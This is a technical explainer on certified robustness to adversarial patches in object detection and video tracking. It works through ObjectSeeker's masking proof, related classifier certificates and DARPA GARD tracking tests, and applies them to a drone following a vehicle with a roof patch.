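# Certified robustness to adversarial patches in video and multi-frame tracking

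## Patches, certificates and trackers

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely. Physical patches are usually printed patterns, placed on or near an object, that cause a computer-vision model to produce wrong output. A certified patch defense is a model whose designers can prove, for a given image, that no patch within stated limits changes a stated part of the output. Researchers have built such defenses since 2019, mostly for single images. Surveillance cameras record video, however, and their operators work with tracks, which are a tracker's records of each target's identity, position and velocity over time. It is still largely unknown how much of a proof about one image carries over to a track.

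Suppose a drone camera follows a vehicle for ten seconds at 30 frames a second, recording 300 frames, and the vehicle has a patch fixed to its roof. The patch is persistent, meaning that it is present in every frame that shows the vehicle, but its appearance changes. It turns with the vehicle, grows as the drone descends and darkens under trees. The operator needs one unbroken track that stays on the right vehicle from start to finish, and she cares little about whether the software detects the vehicle in any particular frame.

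### What the attacker may change

The drone's software first runs an object detector, a model that takes one frame and returns a list of boxes. Each box has four coordinates, a class label such as "vehicle", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The software discards every box whose confidence is below a set threshold. In a hiding attack, the patch on the vehicle's roof lowers the confidence of every box around the vehicle below that threshold, so the vehicle drops off the list even though it is in plain view.

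A proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker can do, and the field's name for that statement is the threat model. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, a paper on certified object detection, write it as a formula. Let x be the clean image, and let r be a grid of the same size with 0 at every pixel inside the patch and 1 everywhere else. The attacked image is then

x′ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x″

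where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and x″ is any image the attacker likes. Outside the patch nothing changes, and inside it everything may. The threat model lists the regions r open to the attacker, which means fixing the number of patches, their size, their shape and where they can go. One square patch that covers 1% of the image, anywhere over the object, is a threat model. A proof for that case gives no assurance against two patches, or against one that covers 5%.

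An attacker can fill even a small patch in too many ways for any test to try them all. A color patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are about 10^7,398 patterns for a single position.

### Tested defenses and proved ones

The evidence for most patch defenses comes from tests. Designers build a filter around a feature that patches share, such as abrupt changes in texture, and measure how well the detector then handles known attacks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine defenses of this kind on pictures of people, using 94 types of patch made with 13 attack methods against 11 detectors. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds the people with few false detections. Undefended detectors averaged 30.7 under hiding attacks. The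 best defense, NutNet, raised the average to 76.5. Another defense, Zmask, averaged 56.7, but its lowest score for any detector and attack was 6.4. Even that lowest score covers only the attacks in the benchmark, and Zheng and colleagues report that the existing defenses became substantially less effective when the attacker knew the defense and optimized the patch against it.

A certificate is a proof that, for a given input, no attack within the threat model changes the guaranteed output. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a 2023 survey by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, defines the goal as F(x′) = O(x) for every x′ in A(x), where F is the defended model, O(x) is the correct answer for the clean image, and A(x) is the set of all attacked images that the threat model permits. The difficulty is proving this for every attacked image. One approach is to cover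 the patch completely with a gray mask. The model then receives the same picture whatever the attacker painted underneath, so the proof only has to cover the patch's possible positions. A 32-pixel square has 148,225 possible positions in a 416 by 416 pixel image, which is few enough for a computer to handle.

A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input that an attacker can break. A sound method may still fail to certify many images on which the model is safe, so researchers report how often the proof succeeds. For detectors, the usual measure is certified recall, the share of labelled objects in a test set for which the certificate holds.

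These figures normally come from checking a condition on a clean photograph and concluding that the model would still give the right answer for every patched version of it. This is a problem for the drone, because the vehicle already has the patch on its roof in the 300 frames and there is no clean version to check. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for image classifiers, models that give a whole image one label. It shows that the standard certificate for masking defenses can never hold for an image on which the attack has worked. The certificate requires the model to give the same label to the image and all its masked versions, but the version whose mask hides the patch gets the original label and the attacked image gets a different one.

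A certificate for a possibly patched image has to prove that the output is the same for every image that differs from the camera's image by at most one patch. The clean image is one of these, so the output must equal the clean output. MRCert achieves this by applying up to four masks at once and following different rules for clean and patched inputs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, its certified accuracy on images with a patch 16 pixels wide was 35.1%, while PatchCURE, the strongest earlier defense in the comparison, failed completely. That is real progress, though a single label for a whole image is much easier to protect than a box around a vehicle. Certified recall measured on clean test images is best read as an estimate of how often the drone's detector would hold up, and the operator can't use it to determine whether a particular frame is safe.

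### From boxes to a track

A tracker turns the detector's separate lists into one history per target. The commonest design, tracking by detection, goes through the same cycle for every frame:

1. The detector runs on the new frame and returns its boxes.
2. The tracker predicts where each existing track should be by now. If the vehicle's box was centered on pixel column 200 and has been moving right by 4 pixels a frame, the prediction is 204. Many trackers use a Kalman filter here, a standard estimator that also keeps a running figure for its own uncertainty.
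3. The tracker matches new boxes to predicted ones, a step called association. A common measure is overlap: the tracker picks the pairing with the greatest total overlap and refuses any pair that overlaps too little.
4. If a track has found a match, the tracker moves it to a weighted average of the predicted and the detected position and corrects its velocity. A track without a match coasts on its prediction, and the tracker adds one to its count of misses.
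5. A box that matches no track may be a new target or a false alarm, so the tracker opens a provisional track and waits. Under a K-of-N rule it confirms the track once the detector has found the target in at least K of N consecutive frames.
6. After a set number of misses in a row the tracker deletes the track.

For illustration, let K = 3 and N = 5, with deletion after 30 misses in a row. If the detector finds the vehicle in frames 1, 2 and 4, the tracker confirms the track at frame 4. Such rules work very well against random errors. If a false box appears at some spot in 5% of frames, independently each time, the chance that it appears in at least three of five given frames is about 0.12%. If the detector independently misses the vehicle in 10% of frames, the chance that it misses 30 given frames in a row is 10^−30.

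That arithmetic assumes that detection failures are independent across frames, and a persistent patch breaks that assumption. The patch on the roof in frame 50 is still there in frame 51, so a pattern that hides the vehicle once has a good chance of hiding it again. Hiding the vehicle for one second is enough to make the tracker delete the track, and when the vehicle reappears, a simple tracker will give it a new identity.

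A certificate for the detector also covers only step 1. Association needs a separate argument because an adversary can attack it directly. *PapMOT* (2025) does this with patches that break the matching between boxes and tracks.

Some trackers have no such cycle. *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (2024), a paper on defending trackers of this second type, describes the task as locating a target through a video from its appearance in the first frame. An operator draws a box around the vehicle once, and the tracker stores that picture and searches each later frame for the area that most resembles it. Some versions keep the first picture throughout, and others update it. These trackers use no list of boxes, class labels or K-of-N rule, so certified recall does not apply to them. If the patch was already on the roof when the operator drew the box, the stored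 picture also contains it, and the attacker has some control over both the stored picture and the area compared with it.

### Where the question comes from

The survey by Xiang and colleagues covers 17 papers on certified defenses as of early 2023. Fourteen deal with image classification, two with object detection and one with semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. The survey's table lists 19 defenses, 16 of them for classification, because two of the papers contribute two each. Seven of the 19 offer only what is usually called certified detection, a proof that an attack either fails or raises an alarm. "Attack-alarm certificate" is a clearer term, because "certified detection" is easily confused with object detection. None of the 17 papers covers tracking, and the survey lists object tracking among the tasks to which the methods still had to be extended. It also leaves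 open whether a complete system would be easier to certify than a single model, because its modules can back each other up, or harder, because it is more complex.

Two limits described in the survey matter more for video than for photographs. The first is patch size. Most of the papers certify against one small patch, typically 2% of the image, but according to the survey, a patch may grow in the picture as a vehicle moves toward it. The second is computing time. Defenses that restrict the model to small pieces of the image can need little computation, but they reach only about 50 to 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where ordinary models exceed 80%. The best masking defenses lose only about one percentage point of accuracy but need 10 to 100 times the computation. At 30 frames a second, the drone has 33 milliseconds for each frame, and a detector that normally takes 10 milliseconds would need at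 least 100 with such a masking defense.

The question is pressing in military sensing because a target's owner has a motive to paint an adversarial patch on its roof. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, opened a four-year program on deceptive inputs in 2019. The call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), included video as one of three types of sensor data, alongside still images and sound, and noted that most video tools simply applied still-image methods to sequences of frames. It encouraged teams to use information over time as well. GARD was basic research, and the call ruled out work on military datasets.

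DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program scored defenses mainly by their accuracy under attack rather than by certified guarantees. The main formula was (M − P) / (N − P), where N is the accuracy without an attack, P the accuracy under attack without a defense, and M the accuracy under attack with the defense. A defense scores 1 if it fully restores the accuracy lost to the attack and 0 if it restores none. The target for video in the last phase was a score above 0.95.

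GARD produced tests on tracking. DARPA's *GARD* page lists Armory, a public testbed for adversarial defenses, among the program's results. Armory's *Scenarios* page describes a test with 20 simulated videos of pedestrians and a tracker called GoTurn, which follows one target marked at the start. The attacker has to use the same patch in every frame, which is almost exactly the drone's situation. Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* reports a later run, and its *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* cover a tracker that follows several targets, also with a test size of 20. The baseline defense was video compression in the first of these tests and apparently JPEG compression in the last. The single-target score is the mean overlap between the tracker's box and the true one. The multi-target score is HOTA, which combines detection and association accuracy.

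| Test | No attack | Attack | Defense, no attack | Defense, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One target, later run | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Several targets, Adversarial Patch attack | 0.55 | 0.32 | not available | not available |
| Several targets, Robust DPatch attack | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

By DARPA's formula, the defense scores exactly 0 in the top row. It scores −2 in the bottom row because compression damaged the tracker more than the attack did. In the Adversarial Patch row, detection accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.18 while association accuracy fell only from 0.62 to 0.57, so nearly all of the harm in that test came through missed or wrong boxes. That is mildly encouraging for efforts to protect a track by certifying its detector. But these results come from particular attacks on small sets of simulated clips, and a stronger patch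 could produce different ones.

In March 2024, a senior official announced that DARPA had passed GARD's defensive tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The US Army has also funded work on certificates themselves, including *ObjectSeeker*, whose acknowledgements list the Army Artificial Intelligence Innovation Institute, part of the Army Research Laboratory. The paper's guarantee covers one image at a time, and its remarks on video concern the amount of computation. For real-time use, Xiang and colleagues suggest running the defense on a subset of the frames. On the drone, that would leave the other frames without a certificate, and the tracker would have to follow objects through them on its own.

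## What a certificate for one frame guarantees

If a tracker relies on a detector, any proof about its tracks has to start from a proof about single frames. The 2023 survey by Xiang and colleagues lists two object detectors with such a proof, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. ObjectSeeker, from 2022, has the higher certified recall at its default settings on all three image datasets its designers tested. It runs an ordinary detector, without retraining, on many altered copies of the frame and combines the results. Its guarantee covers hiding attacks with a single patch.

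### Masking half the frame

Unlike earlier masking defenses, ObjectSeeker does not require the patch size in advance. It draws k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal ones across the frame. For each line, it blanks out one side, runs the detector on what remains, and then does the same with the other side. This produces 4k masked images, or 120 at the default k = 30. If a line misses the patch, the whole patch is on one side of it, so blanking that side removes the patch, whatever its shape.

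Suppose the drone's frame measures 640 by 640 pixels, so the lines are 21 pixels apart. The vehicle fills columns 240 to 400 and rows 280 to 360, and a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, 1% of the frame, sits in the middle of the roof at columns 288 to 352. The nearest vertical line to the right of the patch is at column 357. Blanking everything to the left of that line removes the patch and leaves the last 43 columns of the vehicle. Blanking everything to the right of the line at column 273 leaves the first 33. The horizontal lines leave three rows at best. The detector therefore has to recognize a vehicle from about a quarter of its length. If the patch were on the road some distance from the vehicle, a line could pass between them and the vehicle would stay fully visible.

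The 120 masked images produce a pile of overlapping boxes, many of them around fragments of the same vehicle. To sort them, ObjectSeeker uses a measure called intersection over area (IoA), the share of one box that another box covers:

IoA(a, b) = |a ∩ b| / |a|

Here |a| is the area of box a, and the measure is 0 if the two boxes have different class labels. The procedure for a frame is:

1. Run the detector on the unmasked frame. The results are the base boxes, and the attacker may control all of them.
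2. Run the detector on the 4k masked images and keep the confident results as masked boxes. With YOLOR, one of the two detectors in the paper, the cut-off on everyday photographs is a confidence of at least 0.8.
3. Discard every masked box that has more than a share τ of its area inside a base box of the same class. The default is τ = 0.6.
4. Group the remaining masked boxes that almost contain one another and replace each group with its union.
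5. Output the base boxes and the merged boxes together.

Without an attack, the base box already surrounds the vehicle and the fragments fall inside that box, so step 3 discards them and the output is the ordinary detection. When a patch hides the vehicle from the base run, no base box covers the fragments, so they stay in the output.

### Why one good box is enough

To find out whether an object is safe, Xiang and colleagues take a clean image, the object's true box b_gt and a threat model, and loop over every region where the patch could lie. In the 640-pixel frame, a 64-pixel square has 332,929 possible positions. For each one, the loop goes through the masks that cover the patch completely and looks for a masked box b_m that satisfies

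(|b_m|·τ − |b_m \ b_gt|) / |b_gt| > T

where b_m \ b_gt is the part of the masked box that lies off the object, and T is the share of the object that the final box must cover. If every position has such a box, the object is certified. If even one position has none, the certificate fails. The loop is less work than it looks, because the same 120 masked images serve for all positions.

The image that produced b_m contains none of the attacker's pixels, so b_m appears whatever the attacker paints. The attacker can still create base boxes, but one of them can make step 3 discard b_m only if it covers more than τ·|b_m| of b_m. At most |b_m \ b_gt| of that overlap can lie off the vehicle, so more than τ·|b_m| − |b_m \ b_gt| lies on it. Dividing by |b_gt| shows that the attacker's box covers more than a fraction T of the vehicle. The attacker can therefore delete b_m only by putting another box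 of the same class on the vehicle, which leaves the vehicle detected. If step 3 keeps b_m, b_m covers enough of the vehicle by itself, and step 4 can only make it larger.

Suppose the detector recognizes the vehicle from its last 43 columns and draws its box exactly around them. The box has 3,440 pixels, all on the vehicle, and the vehicle has 12,800. The left side of the condition is 0.6 × 3,440 / 12,800, or about 0.16, so for this patch position the certificate holds at T = 0.1 and fails at T = 0.2.

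Rearranging the formula gives two results that the paper does not state. First, at T = 0 and τ = 0.6, the condition requires only that more than 40% of the masked box lie on the object. Second, the left side can never exceed τ, which it reaches when the masked box matches the true box perfectly. So at the default setting, no certificate can guarantee that the final box covers more than 60% of the vehicle. A higher τ would raise that limit, but step 3 would leave more redundant boxes in the output, and ordinary precision would fall.

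### How often the proof succeeds

Xiang and colleagues ran the loop on three public image collections: VOC (20 kinds of everyday object), COCO (80 kinds), and KITTI (road scenes taken for research on self-driving cars). They used two detectors, YOLOR and one built on a Swin Transformer. The patch was a square covering 1% of the image, and T was 0. A patch is "on" the object if any of its pixels fall inside the object's box, "far" if it is more than 10% of the image's height and width away from the object, and "close" otherwise. They set the confidence thresholds so that the system found 80% of the objects (60% on COCO) when there was no attack. The table gives percentages, and the guarantee includes the class label.

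| Test set and detector | Average precision, undefended | Average precision, ObjectSeeker | Certified recall, far | Certified recall, close | Certified recall, on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 94.3 | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| VOC, Swin | 93.9 | 92.6 | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| COCO, YOLOR | 70.3 | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| COCO, Swin | 69.6 | 68.9 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
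| KITTI, YOLOR | 93.2 | 92.9 | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 |
| KITTI, Swin | 89.5 | 89.4 | 68.8 | 43.7 | 10.5 |

The defense lowers average precision on clean images by about one point or less on COCO and KITTI and slightly more on VOC. The last column applies to the drone, because the patch is on the roof. KITTI's objects are the most relevant, since they are cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and the proof succeeds for about one in ten of them.

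Part of the reason is that the patch in these tests can be larger than its target. According to the paper, 9.7% of the objects in VOC and 47.2% of those in COCO cover less than 1% of the image, so a 1% patch can hide them completely from any detector. Results are better for larger objects. A patch on a vehicle's roof can't be larger than the roof, so the published figures are probably too pessimistic for a small, distant vehicle. An object also counts in these figures only if it can be detected wherever the patch is placed on it, while a real patch stays in one place on the roof.

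The method holds up well when the patch changes size or shape, as long as it stays off the object. As the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall barely changed for far and close patches, but it fell steadily for patches on the object. For rectangular patches on the object, with side ratios from 16:1 to 1:16, certified recall was between 16.8% and 21.3%, against 18.0% for the square. Xiang and colleagues also tried two patches of 0.5% each on 200 VOC images and reported 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for patches on the object. These three figures are estimates rather than proven guarantees, because they checked only about one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions.

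The guarantee suits video well because the proof allows any pixel values inside the patch region, including colors that no printer could produce. The patch can therefore darken under trees or turn with the vehicle without affecting a certificate, as long as it still fits inside a region the threat model allows.

### How little the box has to cover

At T = 0, any overlap with the object satisfies the guarantee, even if the final box touches only a car's rear bumper and otherwise lies on the road. Xiang and colleagues chose this value to match DetectorGuard, and they suggest it may be good enough for counting objects or reading traffic signs, but not for a robot steering between obstacles. The choice matters most for a patch on the object. Averaged over a range of thresholds, certified recall for YOLOR on VOC is 34.5% for far patches and 25.7% for close ones, but only 4.35% for patches on the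 object, down from 18.0% at T = 0.

The IoA standard also sets no upper limit on the size of the box. A box around the entire frame covers 100% of the vehicle and passes at any T below 1, though it is useless for association. Xiang and colleagues point out that any defense that only raises an alarm can therefore count as one that finds the object, if it answers each alarm with a frame-sized box of every class.

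The stricter measure is intersection over union (IoU), the shared area of two boxes divided by the total area they cover, which penalizes a box for being too large as well as too small. A variant of ObjectSeeker that works only against far patches certifies an IoU above 0.5 for 48.3% of the objects in VOC and 37.8% of those in COCO with YOLOR. Xiang and colleagues call an IoU guarantee significantly more challenging for close patches and patches on the object, and leave it to future work. Against those patches, the drone's operator can have a proof that some box touches her vehicle, but the paper offers no proof that the box fits it.

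### Computing time

At k = 30 the detector runs 121 times per frame, 120 times on masked images and once on the unmasked frame. At 30 frames a second that is 3,630 runs a second, or 36,300 for the ten-second clip. A detector that takes 10 milliseconds per run would need about 1.2 seconds for each frame on a single processor.

Xiang and colleagues report a version that processes VOC images at 25 frames a second, using k = 10, images of 640 pixels and eight graphics processors (GPUs). With images of 1,280 pixels, one frame took 770.6 milliseconds on one GPU and 117.4 on eight. Shrinking the images to 640 pixels cut the eight-GPU time to 39.6 milliseconds and lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%, figures that match the far-patch case. At 320 pixels, certified recall fell to 41.2%. Even the fast version misses the drone's limit of 33 milliseconds a frame, and a small drone is unlikely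 to carry eight GPUs. A ground station could do the work, or an analyst could run the full version on the recording afterwards, as the paper suggests for security footage.

Some newer work tries to solve a similar problem in image classifiers. PatchCleanser, a widely used masking defense for classifiers, applies masks in pairs, so its running time grows with the square of the number of masks. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) replace the pairs with one round of single masks, placed so that a fixed number of them, six in most of the experiments, cover each possible patch position. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, they report 75.5% certified accuracy, against 62.1% for PatchCleanser with the same type of model.

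The proof behind those numbers looks incomplete. The paper's four theorems concern how many masks it takes to hide a patch wherever it lies, but CertMask chooses the final label by a vote. If the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label. Suppose there are 1,176 masks, which is what the paper's formula gives for a 32-pixel patch, a 48-pixel mask and an image 224 pixels wide. The six masks that cover the patch give the correct label, "truck", but a certificate has to assume that the attacker controls the other 1,170 predictions. If the attacker turns one of them into "truck", six into "bus" and the rest into "car", then "truck" appears seven times, "bus" appears exactly six times, and CertMask returns "bus". None of the four theorems rules this out, so CertMask's certified figures are best treated as provisional until someone proves that the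 vote is safe.

ObjectSeeker already works in a single round, so CertMask's main efficiency gain would not help it. Small masks would help in a different way, because a window slightly larger than the patch leaves both ends of the vehicle in view at once. Xiang and colleagues note that any set of masks can replace the halves as long as some of them remove the whole patch. But with a 64-pixel patch and 96-pixel windows, covering the drone's frame once would take 400 masks, compared with 120 halves, and the defender would have to know the patch size in advance. Lyu and colleagues name video as a possible extension of their method.

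### From a test photograph to a live frame

Certified recall is an average over objects in thousands of unrelated photographs. A track consists of 300 pictures of the same vehicle, and neighboring pictures are nearly identical, so the proof tends to succeed or fail for long stretches. With a certified recall of 18%, a given vehicle could be certified in all 300 frames or in none.

The loop needs both the clean image, which the drone never has, and the true box. Xiang and colleagues state that the loop is for evaluation and that a deployed system runs only the five detection steps.

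MRCert, by Zhou and colleagues, certifies a classifier's answer without needing the clean image. The live image may already have a patch, so some of the images that the certificate must cover differ from the clean one by two patches, and a single mask no longer removes both. MRCert first checks whether the label stays the same under every pair of masks. If it doesn't, MRCert looks for one mask after which any two further masks leave the label unchanged, which indicates that this mask has removed the patch. It certifies the answer if the label also stays the same under any three further masks.

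MRCert certified 35.1% of the successfully attacked ImageNet pictures when patches were 16 pixels wide, and 24.8% when they were 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the image. It certified fewer clean pictures than PatchCURE, with 57.8% against 63.5% at 16 pixels and 39.5% against 53.4% at 32. Certifying the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one GPU, or about 2.4 seconds a picture.

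ObjectSeeker may be in a better position than the classifiers here. Xiang and colleagues do not make the following argument, but it rests entirely on their proof. The proof holds for any image and any reference box, even if the image is not clean or b_gt is not the true box. So one can run the loop on the live frame, using the box where the tracker expects the vehicle as the reference. If the loop succeeds, the guarantee also covers the clean frame, so ObjectSeeker would have put a box of the same class in the same place there. This is because the real position of the patch is among those the loop checks, and for that position the loop found the vehicle in an image without any of the attacker's pixels.

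The obstacle that blocks the older classifier certificates does not arise, because the loop never requires the unmasked frame to agree with the masked ones. Suppose that the patch completely hides the vehicle from the base run in the drone's frame. If a position that the loop might check starts at column 273 or further right, the mask that blanks everything from column 273 onward covers both that position and the real patch, and leaves the first 33 columns of the vehicle visible. If the position starts further left, it ends before column 357, so the mask that blanks everything before column 357 covers both the position and the real patch, and leaves the last 43 columns of the vehicle visible. Two good detections, one from each end of the vehicle, therefore certify the live frame against every position.

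On a clean photograph, either of those detections would be enough for a patch in the middle of the roof, so the live test is stricter and will probably succeed less often than certified recall suggests. The paper does not report how often it succeeds. The test needs no extra detector runs, since ObjectSeeker has already processed all the masked images, but it depends on closely spaced lines. With k = 10 the lines are 59 pixels apart, no vertical line falls between the front of the vehicle and the patch, and only the strip at the other end remains. Like the threat model, the test covers only one patch of at most the assumed size. It becomes nearly worthless if the reference box is very large, because a detection almost anywhere would then satisfy it. If the loop fails, the operator cannot tell from that whether an attack is under way.

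### Boxes that should not be there

ObjectSeeker guarantees that a box appears on the vehicle but does not limit the other boxes. An attacker can use the patch to create vehicles that do not exist, and has many chances to do so because false boxes can come from the unmasked frame and from every masked image in which the patch is still visible. Xiang and colleagues leave these attacks to future work. They suggest, without a proof, running a classifier on each box and removing those whose labels do not match.

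The live test would give a stronger filter if the system kept only the boxes for which the loop succeeds, because each would then be supported by at least one image free of the attacker's pixels. But the filter would also delete real vehicles whenever the loop failed for them, and an attacker might try to cause those failures. The system would gain protection against phantoms but lose some protection against hiding attacks.

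Classifiers can avoid this choice with an attack-alarm certificate, as in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Its method, HiCert, masks the image in many places and warns if any masked version gets a different label from the full image or has low confidence. It certifies a clean image if every masked version either has the correct label or has low confidence. The proof again relies on the mask that covers the patch. If that masked version has the correct label, it differs from the attacked image's wrong label, which triggers the warning. If it has any other label, its low confidence triggers the warning.

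Earlier defenses of this type could not certify an image if even one masked version got the wrong label, and Zhou and colleagues report that the best of them failed on about one ImageNet image in four. For a 2% patch, HiCert narrowed the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy from 9.1 points to 0.1. The extra coverage brings false warnings, since a clean image that qualifies only because one of its masked versions has low confidence also triggers the warning. When a drone is following a vehicle, each false warning leaves the operator without a reliable answer for that frame.

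## What a patch can do across a sequence of frames

ObjectSeeker's certificate covers one patch in one frame. A certificate for a clip also requires an assumption about how the patch in one frame relates to the patch in the next. Several such assumptions appear in published work, and some exclude the case of a vehicle that carries its patch through every frame.

### Five threat models for a clip

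Let x_1, …, x_N be the clean frames, with N = 300 for the drone, and let x′_1, …, x′_N be the attacked ones. R is the list of regions that the patch may occupy in a frame. As in the formula for a single image, r_t is 0 inside the patch in frame t and 1 outside it.

- Model A, the roaming patch: in every frame the attacker picks a new region r_t from R and new pixels x″_t, so that x′_t = r_t ⊙ x_t + (1 − r_t) ⊙ x″_t. This is ObjectSeeker's threat model applied to each frame separately.
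- Model B, the attached patch: the attacker picks one area on the target's surface before the clip begins. The camera's position then determines r_t, but the attacker still chooses x″_t freely in each frame.
- Model C, the printed patch: the attacker picks one area and one pattern p. In frame t the region shows g_t(p), where g_t stands for the effect of light, angle, distance and blur on the print.
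- Model D, the corrupted frames: the attacker chooses up to m of the N frames and replaces them with any images at all. The others stay clean.
- Model E, the small shared change: the attacker picks one image δ with every value between −ε and ε, and adds it to every frame, so that x′_t = x_t + δ.

The drone's vehicle belongs to model C if its patch is a print. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, write out that case for a decal on a vehicle's roof. In simplified notation, their attacked frame is

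x′ = (1 − α) ⊙ x + α ⊙ print(warp(p))

where warp lays the pattern on the roof as the camera sees it, print imitates the printer, and α is a soft mask that runs from 0 outside the decal to 1 inside it. If the roof carried a screen that changed its picture, the vehicle would belong to model B. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, a study of how well patches work from different viewpoints, explicitly leave such displays out.

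### Which proofs cover the roof patch

None of these papers orders the five models, but the definitions imply an order. An attacker in model B can choose the pixels that a print would show, so every clip in model C is also in model B. An attacker in model A can choose the region that an attached patch would occupy, so every clip in model B is also in model A, provided that R contains each of those regions. A proof for the roaming patch therefore also covers a real printed patch.

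Cameras can spread a patch's effect beyond the patch itself. Pixels at the edge of a decal mix its colors with the roof's, and blur widens that border, so the region has to include every pixel where α is above 0. Automatic exposure is harder to handle, because a bright patch can make the camera darken the whole frame. Video compression can also carry traces of the patch into neighboring blocks of pixels and later frames. ObjectSeeker's proof assumes that nothing outside the region changes, so it applies only when the drone's camera and video link keep the patch's effects inside the region.

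A proof for model A is pessimistic because it must cover an attacker with so many choices. A color patch of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. The attacker sets them once in model C, but sets 3,686,400 values over the clip in models A and B. The roaming patch also has 332,929 possible positions in the 640-pixel frame, of which only 1,649 lie wholly on a vehicle that measures 160 by 80 pixels.

Assuming that the pattern is a print does not strengthen ObjectSeeker's guarantee, because its proof never uses the patch's pixels. Assuming that the patch stays in one place on the roof can strengthen it. Suppose a track is confirmed after three detections in five frames, and a patch near the front of the roof blocks the certificate in frames 1 and 2, while one near the rear blocks it in frames 4 and 5. A roaming patch can use both positions, which leaves only frame 3 certified. An attached patch can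 use only one, so three frames stay certified, which is enough to prove that the track will be confirmed. This advantage disappears if the operator wants a guarantee for every frame, because one bad position in one frame then defeats the proof whether the patch is roaming or attached.

Model D covers a roof patch that is visible throughout the 300-frame clip only if m = N = 300, because the patch alters every frame that shows it. A proof for m = 149 therefore does not apply. If trees hide the roof for 50 frames, m must still be at least 250. At m = 300 the attacker may replace the entire clip, so no useful proof is possible. Model D suits threats that alter few frames, such as a faulty radio link or a roadside poster that is in view for half a second. A majority vote over frames can still help against a persistent patch if frame-wise certificates limit how many of the detector's outputs the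 patch can change, even if it alters every frame.

A proof for model E does not cover the roof patch because the patch changes pixel values too much and because it moves. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the roof is a mid-gray 0.5, a black-and-white print changes its pixels by 0.5. *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* (Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio, 2026) uses bound propagation to certify video models against small pixel changes, and reports certified accuracy below 8% for five of its six models at ε = 0.1. Model E also adds the same change to the same pixels in every frame, but a 64-pixel patch moving 4 pixels a frame shares no pixel with its starting position after 16 frames.

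Varghese and colleagues handle the movement in a benchmark where the changes stay inside boxes that follow each object, but they keep the limit ε, so their "adversarial patch" is much weaker than a printed one. Sharing one change across all frames makes a proof easier, because a clip of 30 color frames at 32 by 32 pixels has 92,160 values, while a shared change has only 3,072. By the paper's own definitions, an attacker who can change each frame independently is more powerful for a given ε, because that attacker can also make the same change to every frame. The paper nevertheless argues at one point that correlated changes make an attacker strictly more powerful.

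### Distance, turning and cover

An object's width and height in the image are inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, so halving the distance doubles the width and height of both the patch and the vehicle and quadruples their areas. Suppose the drone looks straight down from 60 meters and sees the vehicle at 160 by 80 pixels, with a 64-pixel patch in the middle of the roof. The last column gives how much of the vehicle's length remains visible at its two ends when ObjectSeeker, with 30 lines in each direction, masks the whole patch.

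| Distance | Patch, pixels | Share of the frame | Share of the vehicle | Columns left at either end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 32 × 32 | 0.25% | 32% | 14 or 24 of 80 |
| 60 m | 64 × 64 | 1% | 32% | 33 or 43 of 160 |
| 30 m | 128 × 128 | 4% | 32% | 92 or 81 of 320 |

Certificates for image classifiers mostly depend on the patch's share of the frame. A masking defense such as PatchCleanser uses masks large enough for a stated patch size, and its proof no longer holds if the patch is too large for the masks to cover. Voting defenses classify many small pieces of the image and take the majority label. According to the 2023 survey by Xiang and colleagues, the correct label is safe if it leads by more than twice the number of votes the patch can affect. If the pieces are strips 20 columns wide, one starting at each of the frame's 640 columns, a 64-pixel patch touches 83 strips and a 128-pixel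 patch touches 147, so the lead must exceed 166 votes for the smaller patch and 294 for the larger.

If the drone descends from 60 meters to 30 at 3 meters a second, the patch grows past 2% of the frame after 5.9 seconds. A certificate for a 2% patch, the size most papers use, would cover the first 175 frames but not the last 125.

ObjectSeeker depends mainly on the patch's share of the target, because the detector has to recognize the vehicle from what the masks leave visible. That share stays at 32% during the descent while the visible ends gain pixels, so a closer view should make certification easier. Published tests show certified recall falling as the patch on an object gets larger, but the object in those tests stayed the same size, so the results don't describe a descent. The certification loop still needs a patch size, and Xiang and colleagues note that nobody can certify against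 an unbounded attack. A fixed limit of 64 pixels would silently exclude the real patch once the drone dropped below 60 meters. A limit relative to the vehicle, such as any square up to 40% of its length, would stay correct as the view changes.

Turning affects the certificate even when the distance is constant. A 64-pixel square turned by 45 degrees spans 91 rows and 91 columns, and the smallest upright square that contains it covers 2% of the frame. If R lists only upright 64-pixel squares, the patch is outside the threat model halfway through a bend. ObjectSeeker's straight masks also hide more of the vehicle when it turns. When the vehicle is parallel to the frame's edge, a perfectly placed mask can leave up to 30% of it visible. At 45 degrees, the mask can leave at most one corner, with about 12% of the vehicle, so the certificate is likely to fail in consecutive frames during the turn.

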